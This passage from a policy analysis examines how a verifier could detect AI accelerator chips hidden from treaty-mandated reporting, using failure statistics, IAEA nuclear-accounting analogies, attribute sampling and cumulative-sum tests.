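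A violator with no interest in secret AI projects could still profit from a generous allowance by selling the chips it moves. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which would make 240 worth $7.5 million and 1,920 worth $60 million. The illegal market is established, and in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

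### Whether a few hundred chips are worth hiding

A sceptic could reply that none of this deserves much effort. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 12 million H100s were in use at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter operation two quarters after sale. 240 of the faster chips are 0.006% of that total. They may also be scattered across hundreds of nodes, whereas large training runs need chips that can exchange data quickly.

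Scattering hinders a violator most when the chips stay where they are, because chips removed from the building can be regrouped. As Shavit explains, large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so training divides them among many chips that must stay synchronised. One GPU in each of 240 nodes is poorly suited to this, but thirty complete nodes contain the same number of GPUs in well-connected groups of eight. An allowance that lets whole nodes fail to report is therefore more useful to a violator than its size alone suggests.

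Slow connections are also becoming less of an obstacle. In DiLoCo, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and combine their results only occasionally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard tests. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), such methods also tolerate participants that drop in and out, and they seem to work better as models get larger.

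However, a 12-billion-parameter model is small by frontier standards, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a warning that it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with the frontier. A violator may also accept some inefficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run split among 20 data centres that costs 30% more than a centralised one, which a state could easily afford. The 30% is illustrative rather than measured, but applied to Shavit's run on 240 of the faster chips, it would raise the time from 318 days to 414.

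Shavit notes that inference (running a trained model) needs far less communication between chips than training does, and that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can copy them undetectably. If one copy of a model fills an eight-GPU node, 240 chips can run 30 copies, which don't need to exchange data. Baker and colleagues say it isn't clear that a frontier model must run at a large scale to be dangerous.

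A violator could also fine-tune an existing model, a form of post-training that adapts it to particular tasks. Reaching the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 operations would take three days on 240 of the faster chips, or about ten days on 240 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that fine-tuning could be the main source of risk if available models are generally capable but can't yet do a specific dangerous task. In that case a violator wouldn't need to train a large model itself, and comparing its hidden chips with those needed for a frontier training run would greatly understate what it could do.

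Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's chips. This seems right for any harm that takes a fixed amount of computing. The share matters more if the concern is that a violator will overtake its rivals, but a few hundred chips are a tiny share and almost useless for that.

A violator may also have other sources of chips. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations in different places can add up, for example when unexplained computing in declared data centres is combined with computing in undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide may be impossible to trace to an owner. A state that controls 1% of those has about 10,000 chips and little reason to risk an inspection for another 240. The allowance is more useful to an operator whose only chips are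 on the declared inventory.

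## Whether the threshold should change with cluster size

A quorum percentage that suits one cluster size is too strict or too loose for another, because chance affects the share of accelerators that report much more in small clusters than in large ones. A regulator that oversees many clusters would probably still like to set one quorum for all of them, such as 99%, because operators would understand it and nobody would have to calculate anything.

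### Three rules on three clusters

The simplest rule allows 1% of the inventory to be missing, whatever the cluster's size. Alternatively, the verifier could allow the same number of missing chips in every cluster. Or it could use the Poisson calculation described earlier to set each cluster's allowance so that an honest cluster fails at most one check in 10,000.

It is natural to base the fixed number on the goal quantity. In Shavit's example, 314 H100s at full speed could complete the training run in a year. If the verifier therefore wants to detect 314 hidden chips, an allowance of 313 detects them with certainty, because a cluster with 314 hidden chips exceeds the allowance even if none of its chips are broken.

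The table below compares the rules at Meta's hardware failure rate, with five-day repairs. The last column is for a violator that repairs its GPUs in 12 hours, keeps the healthy GPUs in faulty nodes reporting, and accepts a one-in-10,000 risk of failing a check. Where the statistical rule has two figures, the first is for a cluster where only failed GPUs stop reporting, and the second is for a cluster where every GPU in a faulty node stops reporting.

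| Rule | Cluster | Allowance | False alarms if only the failed GPU is silent | False alarms if its node is silent | Chips a violator could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 180,000 | 57% | 7 |
| 1% | 16,384 | 163 | Practically none | 97% | 152 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | Practically none | Almost 100% | 963 |
| 313 chips | 1,024 | 313 | Practically none | Practically none | 310 |
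| 313 chips | 16,384 | 313 | Practically none | 6% | 302 |
| 313 chips | 100,000 | 313 | Practically none | Almost 100% | 276 |
| Statistical | 1,024 | 9 or 72 | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 | 6 or 69 |
| Statistical | 16,384 | 53 or 424 | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 | 42 or 413 |
| Statistical | 100,000 | 240 or 1,920 | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 | 203 or 1,883 |

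If whole nodes fail to report, the flat 1% threshold is too strict for all three clusters, because an average of 1.5% of nodes are out. The smallest cluster is allowed one missing node, but two or more are out 57% of the time. The largest is allowed 125 missing nodes but averages 187, so it would pass less than once in a million checks.

If only failed GPUs go silent, the same 1% threshold is too loose. An honest operator of 100,000 GPUs needs room for 240 silent GPUs, but the threshold allows 1,000, and only a violator would benefit from the other 760.

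No single percentage suits every cluster size. If nodes go silent, a 2% allowance would be enough for the largest cluster, but the smallest would still fail 30% of its checks because 2% allows only two of its nodes to be silent. The smallest cluster needs 7%, which in a cluster of 100,000 chips is 7,000, more than three times what an honest operator needs.

The fixed limit protects the goal at every cluster size, but an operator with a small cluster of 1,024 GPUs could sell 30% of them and still pass. That is acceptable only if the verifier doesn't mind losing fewer than 314 chips. In the largest cluster, an honest operator can't meet the limit if whole nodes fail to report.

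Honest operators can meet the statistical allowance in every row, so it is the best of the three for avoiding false alarms. However, its calculation does not use the goal quantity. When whole nodes go silent, it would let a violator hide 413 chips in the middle cluster and 1,883 in the largest, both more than the 314 that the verifier wanted to detect.

### A falling percentage and a rising number

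The statistical allowance, as a share of the cluster, is approximately

f + 3.72 × √(s × f ÷ N)

Here f is the outage fraction, N is the number of chips in the cluster, and s is the number of chips that each failure silences, which is one or eight in these examples. The formula leaves out the small correction of two failures, which matters mainly in small clusters. The first term is the same at every cluster size. The second term allows for unusually bad days, and it halves when the cluster becomes four times as large, because random variation averages out over more chips.

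The share of GPUs that an honest operator must be allowed to leave unreported falls from 0.88% in a cluster of 1,024 to 0.24% in a cluster of 100,000, or from 7.0% to 1.9% if whole nodes stop reporting. A cluster of a million GPUs would need 0.20% or 1.6%. The share can't fall below the outage fraction, about 0.19% or 1.5%, so it would barely shrink in clusters larger than that.

As clusters grow, the percentage needed for honest failures falls towards the outage fraction, but the number of chips it covers rises from 9 to 240 and then to about 2,035, or from 72 to 1,920 and then to about 16,300. A regulator could tighten the quorum from 99.12% to 99.80% as its operators expand and still give each of them room to hide hundreds of times as many chips.

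The percentage also falls this far only if the verifier knows the average outage well. If its estimate could be off by 10% in either direction, the error could reach 0.2 chips in the smallest cluster, well below the ordinary variation of about 1.4. In the largest, it could reach 19 chips, more than the ordinary variation of about 14. The error and the variation are equal at about 53,000 GPUs. If the estimate could be off by 50%, which is more realistic given how much published failure rates differ, they are equal at only about 2,100 GPUs. For most large clusters, uncertainty about the average therefore matters more than ordinary variation, and it doesn't shrink as a percentage when the cluster grows.

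### When breakdowns reach the goal quantity

Since the average number of broken chips rises in proportion to cluster size, at some size it must equal any goal quantity the verifier chooses. That crossover size is

goal quantity ÷ outage fraction

An honest cluster has as many chips missing on an average day as a violator needs to hide, 314, when it has about 168,000 GPUs if only failed GPUs stop reporting, or about 21,000 if whole nodes do. With an allowance of 313, the honest cluster would then fail about half its checks. Raising the allowance to 382 would make false alarms rare again in the cluster of 168,000, but an operator that repaired its GPUs in 12 hours could then hide about 328 chips. At this size and above, no quorum can protect the goal by itself.

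The difficulty begins somewhat below the crossover size, because an honest operator also needs an allowance for days with unusually many failures. The statistical allowance reaches 313 at about 135,000 GPUs, or at about 11,000 if nodes go silent. Between these sizes and the crossover, the verifier can still protect the goal, but only by accepting more false alarms. The 16,384-GPU cluster is in this range if its nodes go silent, which is why it fails 6% of checks in the table.

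How the operator repairs its nodes therefore changes the answer by a factor of eight or more. With the goal at 314 chips, a quorum is adequate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs if healthy GPUs keep reporting during repairs. If whole nodes stop reporting for five days at a time, the same cluster is almost five times too large for a quorum.

The choice of goal matters even more. In terms of chips three times as fast as an H100, 21 could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a year, and 10,600 could match the training run for Grok 4. Those goals have very different crossovers:

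| Hidden chips to detect | Crossover if only the failed GPU is silent | Crossover if its node is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11,000 GPUs | 1,400 GPUs |
| 314 | 168,000 GPUs | 21,000 GPUs |
| 10,600 | 5.7 million GPUs | 710,000 GPUs |

A goal quantity also shrinks as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the crossover for 314 chips would fall from 168,000 GPUs to 56,000 in a year, even with no change in hardware reliability.

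### Plutonium that goes missing on paper

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar crossover decades ago. Accounting is central to how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) defines "material unaccounted for" as the amount a plant should have according to its records, minus the amount physically there. If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 950 kg, it should have 250 kg left. If staff then measure 245 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. The handbook notes that such a gap isn't in itself a sign of diversion, but it does estimate how much could have been diverted. Similarly, a count of missing chips isn't in itself a sign of diversion, but it does estimate how many chips could have been diverted.

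The nuclear equivalent of a goal quantity is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The term comes from the IAEA's model agreement with states, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes as aiming at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". This figure is open to dispute, since a more sophisticated weapon might need only 2 or 3 kg, but it doesn't fall every year.

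A missing 8 kg of plutonium is hardest to detect at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium is dissolved in acid and spread through tanks and pipes, so staff have to measure it rather than count it. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA couldn't meet its own detection goal at large reprocessing plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reviewed his argument, which applies to plants such as Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. At Rokkasho, 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through annually, while measurement errors at such plants are typically about 1%.

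Miller used the IAEA's formula for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories

The factor of 3.29 comes from the IAEA's desired standard of a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm level must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. A real loss must exceed that level by another 1.645 standard deviations to set off the alarm 95% of the time. For Rokkasho, with one inventory a year, Miller calculated that the smallest loss that would meet this standard was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

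A loss of 8 kg would be almost undetectable. The formula implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg and an alarm level of about 123 kg. With 8 kg missing, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Even if the plant cut its measurement error to 0.3%, the smallest detectable loss would be 74 kg, or nine significant quantities.

Through the mid-1980s, the IAEA aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of a plant's annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1995). The two amounts were equal for a plant that processed about 30 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel a year. Among the plants that had been under full safeguards until then, only the one at Tokai in Japan was above that size, so the switch from the fixed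 amount to the percentage had little practical effect until larger plants came along.

A "whichever is larger" rule for chips would have the same weakness. An honest cluster of any size could pass, but above the crossover, so could a cluster hiding the goal quantity or more. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) criticise the IAEA's version of the rule, which they say lowered its detection standard to what its methods could already achieve. The IAEA phased the rule out, and its revised criteria of 1991 don't mention it. Lyman suspects that dropping the rule also hid how poorly accounting performed, though he acknowledges that others saw the change as an attempt to raise standards.

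This is a good reason for a verifier of AI clusters to publish the goal quantity and the allowance separately, so that anyone can see when the allowance exceeds the goal quantity.

### What the IAEA did instead

One response was to check more often. Rokkasho's weekly throughput would be about 144 kg, and the same formula then gives a smallest detectable loss of less than 5 kg. Miller showed that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg, but a violator could instead take a little each week. A full inventory of a large plant also takes about a week, as Lyman points out, so operators have to estimate the material still in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running.

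The IAEA also relies on evidence other than measurement. Its guidance on designing reprocessing plants explains that checking a large plant as thoroughly as a small one by measurement alone would take huge resources. Inspectors therefore also verify that the plant matches its declared design, use cameras and seals, and monitor transfers between tanks. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that stolen material has to leave by some physical route, so inspectors can watch the routes. Kuperman and colleagues consider such measures useful but no substitute for better accounting, since cameras and seals can't cover all the pipes, pumps and valves.

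The record supports some of that doubt. In 2005, staff at the Thorp plant in Britain discovered that a broken pipe had leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities. According to Lyman, nobody had noticed the loss for eight months, although the operator had described its frequent accounting as fully operational. However, the accountants were the first to notice that something was wrong, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning.

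Another option is to accept more false alarms. Lyman argued in 2005 that a 5% rate was no longer strict enough for plutonium, and that people had learned to tolerate false alarms at airports for the sake of security. In 2014, he and his co-authors warned that too many alarms can lead operators to ignore them or switch off the equipment. For large clusters the gain would be small, because the false-alarm rate has little effect on their allowance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also lists rare false positives as a design goal, so that checks on AI hardware don't disrupt developers' work.

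### Where the comparison fails

Chips can be counted one by one, unlike plutonium in a reprocessing plant. The IAEA distinguishes between plants that handle loose material and "item facilities", where the material stays in separate objects such as fuel rods. It normally expects all the material at an item facility to be accounted for. If the inventory and the records differ there, the IAEA generally looks for mistakes or gaps in the records instead of calculating whether measurement error could explain the difference.

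A data centre is much closer to an item facility. When 187 of 100,000 GPUs fail to report, the verifier knows which 187 they are and is uncertain only about why each failed to report. Missing plutonium can't be identified this way, because 187 kg of it may be dust inside a machine or just an error in the estimate. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai-mura, about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator eventually spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, which brought the figure below 10 kg. Finding out what happened to 187 GPUs should be far easier.

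The errors also grow differently with size. Miller's detectable loss is about 3.3% of throughput at a plant of any size, because a 1% measurement error stays at 1%. If chips fail independently, the ordinary variation in the number of failed chips grows only with the square root of the cluster size. Applying the 3.29 rule to 100,000 GPUs gives a detectable loss of about 45 chips, or 0.045%. But a violator can repair broken chips faster and let other chips go unreported in their place, so the average number of breakdowns matters again, as well as the variation around it.

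More frequent inventories reduce the accounting error for plutonium, because less material passes through the plant between them, but more frequent checks do not lower the crossover for chips. A GPU that takes five days to repair is missing whether the verifier checks once a day or once an hour.

Nuclear inspectors and GPU cluster verifiers both depend on data that the operator can distort. Frequent accounting at a reprocessing plant needs a trial period to establish normal errors, and an operator could make those errors look larger by adding and removing material at random during this period. A GPU operator could similarly switch off healthy nodes during the months when the verifier measures the cluster's outage fraction. According to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the IAEA planned to compare suspicious figures with those from similar plants, but there were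 very few such plants and most had unique designs. Comparison should work better for GPU clusters, since many of them use the same servers.

### Servers, halls and whole operators

Everything so far has treated a cluster as a single unit with one allowance. An operator with 100,000 GPUs could gain a good deal by declaring them as many small clusters, since small clusters need a larger percentage. The total allowance depends on where the verifier applies the limit:

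| Unit with its own allowance | Number of units | Missing GPUs allowed per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server | 12,500 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Cluster of 1,024 | 98 | 9 | 882 |
| Hall of 10,000 | 10 | 37 | 370 |
| Whole inventory of 100,000 | 1 | 240 | 240 |

All but the first row use the statistical allowance for single-GPU failures. Under a flat 1% rule, splitting a cluster doesn't increase the total allowance, and rounding down may slightly reduce it. A fixed number per cluster is the easiest rule to exploit by splitting. If 98 clusters were each allowed 313 missing GPUs, more than 30,000 could be missing in total.

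Allowing one missing GPU per server lets 12.5% of the inventory go missing, whatever the size of the cluster, though the rule may seem strict to someone inspecting a single server. At any moment only about 1.5% of servers contain a failed GPU, but the rule gives every server the same allowance. A violator could therefore remove one GPU from nearly every server, and each server would still pass.

Under the opposite, all-or-nothing rule, a server counts only if all eight of its GPUs report. This works for bad reports but not for missing ones, because each dead GPU then counts as eight missing GPUs. An honest operator of 100,000 GPUs would need an allowance of 1,920 even if the seven healthy GPUs in each faulty server were reporting, and a violator could use that allowance to remove whole servers. If failing the check stops a server from working, the rule would also leave seven good GPUs idle,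 whereas Petrie and Aarne suggest that configurations could tolerate partial hardware failure. Counting missing GPUs individually, while letting a bad report fail its whole server, avoids both problems.

A separate limit for each hall (a room or building of a data centre) would force a violator to spread out the missing GPUs. With only an overall allowance of 240, they could all come from one hall of 10,000, where they might form a useful group. With hall limits, the verifier also knows where to look, and can continue the check in the other halls if the power fails in one.

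The hall limits can't be equal shares of the overall allowance of 240 GPUs. Each share would be 24, and an honest hall averages nearly 19, so at least one of the ten halls would exceed its limit in about 63% of checks. To keep the chance of any hall exceeding its limit below one in 10,000, each limit has to be 40. Those limits add up to 400, so the verifier has to enforce the overall limit of 240 separately. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the related point that when verification is divided into smaller problems, the margin accepted in each part must be smaller than the margin for the whole, or the parts can add up to too much.

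More units also mean more paperwork. Nuclear inspectors once thought that dividing a plant into more accounting areas would make their checks more effective, but they found that each area needed its own records of every transfer. GPU reports are automatic, so record-keeping should take less work, but moving a server between halls would still mean updating two inventories. A few large halls are probably better than dozens of small zones.

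The highest limit should cover all the clusters that one operator controls. Otherwise an operator could stay within the allowance at every site and combine the hidden chips somewhere else. The crossover of 168,000 GPUs should also apply to the operator's total, since five clusters of 34,000 are each well below it but together exceed it. If the agreement is between states, the limit should cover the whole country's inventory, because a government could collect a few chips from each of its companies. At an outage fraction of 0.19%, a country with a million declared GPUs has about 1,900 out of service on an average day, six times the goal quantity of 314.

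## Checking the chips that did not report

A verifier that can't set a safe allowance for a very large inventory can still find out why chips failed to report. Meeting the quorum makes the collective attestation valid, but the verifier must still account for every missing chip. It opens a case for each one under its serial number and closes the case only when the chip reports again or an inspector sees it.

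A hidden chip then stays on the list of open cases no matter how many other chips report. In the cluster of 100,000 GPUs, about 37 cases would open on an average day, and most would close within a week, without any work from the verifier, as repaired GPUs came back.

A fresh report shows only that a chip is back. The chip could have spent the previous three weeks on a secret training run, so a long absence should prompt a closer check that includes any log the chip keeps of its work.

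### How many missing chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to see every missing chip, because finding one hidden chip is enough to expose a violation. Nuclear inspectors use a method called attribute sampling, in which they check randomly chosen items for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a seal is intact. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives this formula for the number of items to check:

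n = N × (1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items in the group, d is the number of defective items the inspectors want to detect, and b is the accepted chance that the sample contains none of them. For a cluster, N is the number of missing chips and d is the number the operator has hidden.

A random sample of n items leaves out any particular item with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that it leaves out all d hidden items is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

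Suppose 240 GPUs fail to report, the most allowed for the 100,000-GPU cluster, and 50 of them are hidden. If the verifier accepts a 10% chance of finding none of the 50, b^(1/d) is 0.1^(1/50), or about 0.955. The verifier then needs to inspect 240 × (1 − 0.955) = 10.8 GPUs, which rounds up to 11. Sampling from the whole inventory would take about 4,500 inspections for the same chance of detection.

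| Hidden chips | Inspections among 240 missing chips | Inspections among all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 3 | 1,128 |
| 50 | 11 | 4,501 |
| 21 | 25 | 10,385 |
| 1 | 216 | 90,000 |

All the figures are for a 90% chance of detection. The third row matters most for a strict agreement such as the draft treaty. No quorum for this cluster could reliably reveal 21 hidden chips, but 25 inspections could.

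The saving depends on the other 99,760 reports being genuine. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation mechanisms. A verifier that suspects faked reports would also have to sample the chips that did report, at close to the cost in the last column.

The formula gives slightly more inspections than necessary. An IAEA technical manual (1982) explains that it works best when defective items are a small share of the group. The manual also gives a more accurate version, which requires 10 inspections instead of 11 in this example. The difference rarely matters, since Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* shows that an exact calculation saves at most three inspections in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

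Sampling also works above the crossover size, where honest breakdowns outnumber the chips the verifier wants to detect. If 2,035 chips are missing from an inventory of a million, inspecting 15 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of 314 hidden chips. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of missing chips, but remains feasible.

A verifier could keep the number of inspections constant by stating its goal as a percentage, but it would then tolerate more hidden chips in larger inventories. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes such a standard at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where inspectors must have 95% confidence of finding a defect if 3% of the most sensitive items are defective. They need 99 checks for any inventory from about 14,000 items to 10 million. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs,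 3% is 3,000 chips.

If the missing chips are at several sites, the verifier can apply the formula to each site separately, using the full d each time. The IAEA's manual shows that this preserves the overall detection probability however the violator divides the hidden items among the sites. With 48 missing chips at each of five sites, the verifier would inspect three per site, or 15 in all. The extra four come from rounding up at each site.

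The verifier can also accept a lower chance of detection in each round and inspect more often. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. At 50%, the formula gives four inspections per round for the original example. A violator that kept the same 50 chips hidden through four monthly rounds would face at least a 94% chance of detection.

### Access, random choice and identity

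These figures assume that inspectors can reach any chip they choose. A sample of 11 would contain two or three of the 50 hidden chips on average. With two days' notice, the operator could bring back just those few from another building. Inspectors therefore need access within hours. The operator also can't have the right to exclude a room, because it would then claim that all the hidden chips were there.

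The verifier also has to randomly choose which missing chips to check, and the operator mustn't learn the choice early. The verifier can draw the sample after the reporting window closes, when the list of missing chips is final. The operator shouldn't suggest chips, because it would pick ones that really are broken.

The inspector must also be able to identify a chip that no longer works. *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) explains that this kind of sampling has no false alarms because it looks only for unmistakable differences. A GPU with the right serial number is either there or not. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it digitally and physically. On a dead chip, only the physical marking may be readable, which is easier to forge. An operator could buy a dead GPU elsewhere and engrave a hidden chip's number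 on it. If inspectors recognised only half of such fakes, they would need 22 inspections instead of 11 to find the 50 hidden chips.

Finding the right chip in the right rack doesn't show that it is broken, so the inspector should also try to start it and get a signed report from it. If the chip works, the operator should explain why it didn't report earlier, although some faults are intermittent.

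Not every check has to be this thorough. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes how nuclear inspectors can check many items with a simple instrument and progressively fewer with more sensitive ones. For GPUs, the operator could show all 240 serial numbers on a live video call. Inspectors could then examine 11 of the chips in person and send two or three to a laboratory to confirm that they are genuine and broken.

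### Looking for traces of a training run

Shavit's sampling formula is for a different problem, which is to find evidence of a forbidden training run on any chip an operator owns. In his design, a chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of a model in its memory and logs a short fingerprint of it. An inspector who finds a fingerprint from a forbidden run can use it to prove the violation. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is at least

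s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

For the run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the terms are as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired probability of detection | 0.9 |
| H | Operations in the run | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
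| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

The run needs H / (a × T) = 314 chips, or 0.314% of the operator's C chips. A chip that works on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot, given by 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.298% chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence.

The ratio of logarithms converts that chance into the number of inspections needed for 90% detection, about 771. The run lasts a year, so the final term spreads these inspections over about 12 monitoring periods, or 64 chips per period.

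A snapshot from early in the run would not prove that the operator exceeded the limit, because the operator could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to sample each chip. Shavit calculates that this tactic lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%.

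The nuclear formula gives 731 inspections to find 314 hidden chips among 100,000. Shavit's figure is higher mainly because 5% of the chips used in the run would have no snapshot. The two formulas are nearly the same but apply to different groups of chips. A chip used in a forbidden run may be in its rack and reporting normally, so Shavit's verifier has to sample from the entire inventory. A verifier looking for chips that the operator is withholding from attestation already knows which ones to sample, because they did not report.

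Once a hidden chip is back in its rack, an inspector can't observe that it was away, but a logged snapshot would still be there. Shavit's logs would therefore be especially useful for chips that return after a long absence, provided the operator hasn't tampered with them in the meantime.

### Patterns in the absences

Attendance records can help the verifier choose which missing chips to visit first, whereas random sampling treats them all alike. At an outage fraction of 0.19%, very few GPUs should be missing repeatedly. If failures are independent, an honest cluster of 100,000 GPUs should have a GPU missing from three or more of 12 monthly checks only about once in seven years. If a violator hid the same 50 chips all year, all 50 would pass that threshold.

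Honest clusters will have more repeated absences than this calculation implies. Lablup's cluster had a few nodes that failed repeatedly, and a GPU that nobody can repair is absent from every check until someone removes it from the inventory. Three absences are therefore a good reason to inspect a chip but not to declare a violation.

A violator could avoid the pattern by rotating the chips it hides. To keep 50 hidden without any GPU missing more than two monthly checks a year, it would need to rotate through at least 300 GPUs. This is inconvenient if the secret site is in another building, because someone has to keep moving hardware. It is much easier if the chips stay in their racks and the operator only has to choose which reports to block.

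The verifier can also look for groups of chips that stop reporting together. If only failed GPUs stop reporting, the 187 missing on an average day should be scattered over the cluster's 12,500 nodes, and only about one node should have two or more missing. Thirty nodes with all eight missing would be very hard to explain as separate GPU failures.

Ordinary repairs produce the same pattern when technicians switch off whole nodes, so the test is useful only where the operator normally keeps healthy GPUs reporting during repairs. Elsewhere, a node or rack where none of the chips reported is still a good place to send an inspector, who can check them all in one visit.

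Long absences may be the easiest pattern to use. Suppose repair times follow an exponential distribution with an average of five days. Only one repair in 400 would then take more than 30 days, or about 34 a year in the largest cluster. If one failure in 20 also left a GPU beyond repair, roughly 700 GPUs a year would still be missing after 30 days. The verifier could inspect all of them, which would prevent the violator from claiming that a repair never ended.

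### Adding up small excesses

To detect a small number of hidden chips that never push a single count above the allowance, the verifier can keep a running sum of how far each count is above normal. Small excesses then add up over successive checks until the sum crosses a threshold. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies this test, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), to nuclear diversion.

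In the 100,000-GPU cluster, an average of 187 chips are missing. Suppose the verifier wants to notice 20 hidden ones, which would raise the average to 207. It picks the midpoint, 197, and updates the sum every week:

new sum = old sum + missing chips − 197, or zero if the result is negative

If the sum exceeds 50, the verifier sends inspectors. Weekly counts of 205, 211, 199, 216 and 208 would give sums of 8, 22, 24, 43 and 54, so the verifier would send inspectors in the fifth week, even though every count is well within the allowance of 240.

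The running-sum test would detect 20 hidden chips in about six weeks on average. The allowance alone would take more than two years, because a cluster with 20 hidden chips exceeds 240 in about one check in 120. An honest cluster would set off the running-sum alarm roughly once in 15 to 20 years. Each false alarm would lead to 23 inspections, the number needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 20 hidden chips among 207.

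The verifier could lower the alarm level to 20, which would cut the average detection time to less than three weeks. It would then have a false alarm about every 35 weeks, or around 34 unnecessary inspections a year. That rate seems acceptable if an alarm leads only to an inspection, but it would be far too high if every alarm invalidated the attestation.

These figures assume weekly checks and five-day repairs, so that no GPU misses two checks because of the same fault. Daily checks would count one broken GPU about five times and cause many more false alarms unless the verifier adjusted for this. The test also depends on a correct average. If the honest average were really 207, the alarm would go off about every six weeks without any cheating.

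A running sum also limits the violator that repairs its GPUs in 12 hours and hides 203. About 222 chips would be missing from each check, and the alarm would go off within about three weeks. To avoid the alarm, the violator would have to keep the average number missing close to 187 by hiding no more than about 170 chips.

The violator's counts would then be suspiciously steady. The honest cluster's weekly count has a variance of 187, but the violator's would be only about 19, because chance would affect few of its missing chips. Over 12 weekly checks, an honest cluster would have a variance that low about once in 10,000 times. The violator could imitate normal variation by withholding reports from a different number of working chips each week, but it would have to know that the verifier was checking.

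### One strict limit or two levels

A verifier could set two limits on how many chips may fail to report, a low one that triggers an inspection and a higher one that invalidates the attestation. With a single limit, it would have to use the same number for both decisions. The low limit can be strict because a false alarm leads only to a visit, and the higher limit can leave room for uncertainty about the cluster's failure rate.

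For the largest cluster, the trigger could be 210 missing GPUs, which an honest cluster exceeds in at most one check in 20. The limit for invalidity could be 380, the allowance needed at the higher of the two failure rates for Meta's training job. The two designs would treat these clusters as follows:

| Cluster of 100,000 GPUs | Single limit of 240 | Inspection above 210, invalid above 380 |
|---|---|---|
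| Honest, 187 missing on average | Invalid once in 10,000 checks | Inspection after up to one check in 20 |
| Honest, 312 missing on average | Invalid at practically every check | Inspection after practically every check, but rarely invalid |
| 50 hidden, five-day repairs | Invalid at 39% of checks | Inspection after 98% of checks |
| 170 hidden, 12-hour repairs | Passes | Passes without triggering an inspection |

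The second row is a strong argument for setting two limits instead of one. The operator is honest, but the verifier has underestimated how often the operator's GPUs fail. A single limit would make the operator appear to be in constant violation. With two, inspectors would visit, find the broken GPUs and give the verifier a reason to correct its estimate.

With weekly checks, the cluster in the first row would trigger at most two or three inspections a year. If each covered 11 chips, inspectors would examine about 29 chips a year.

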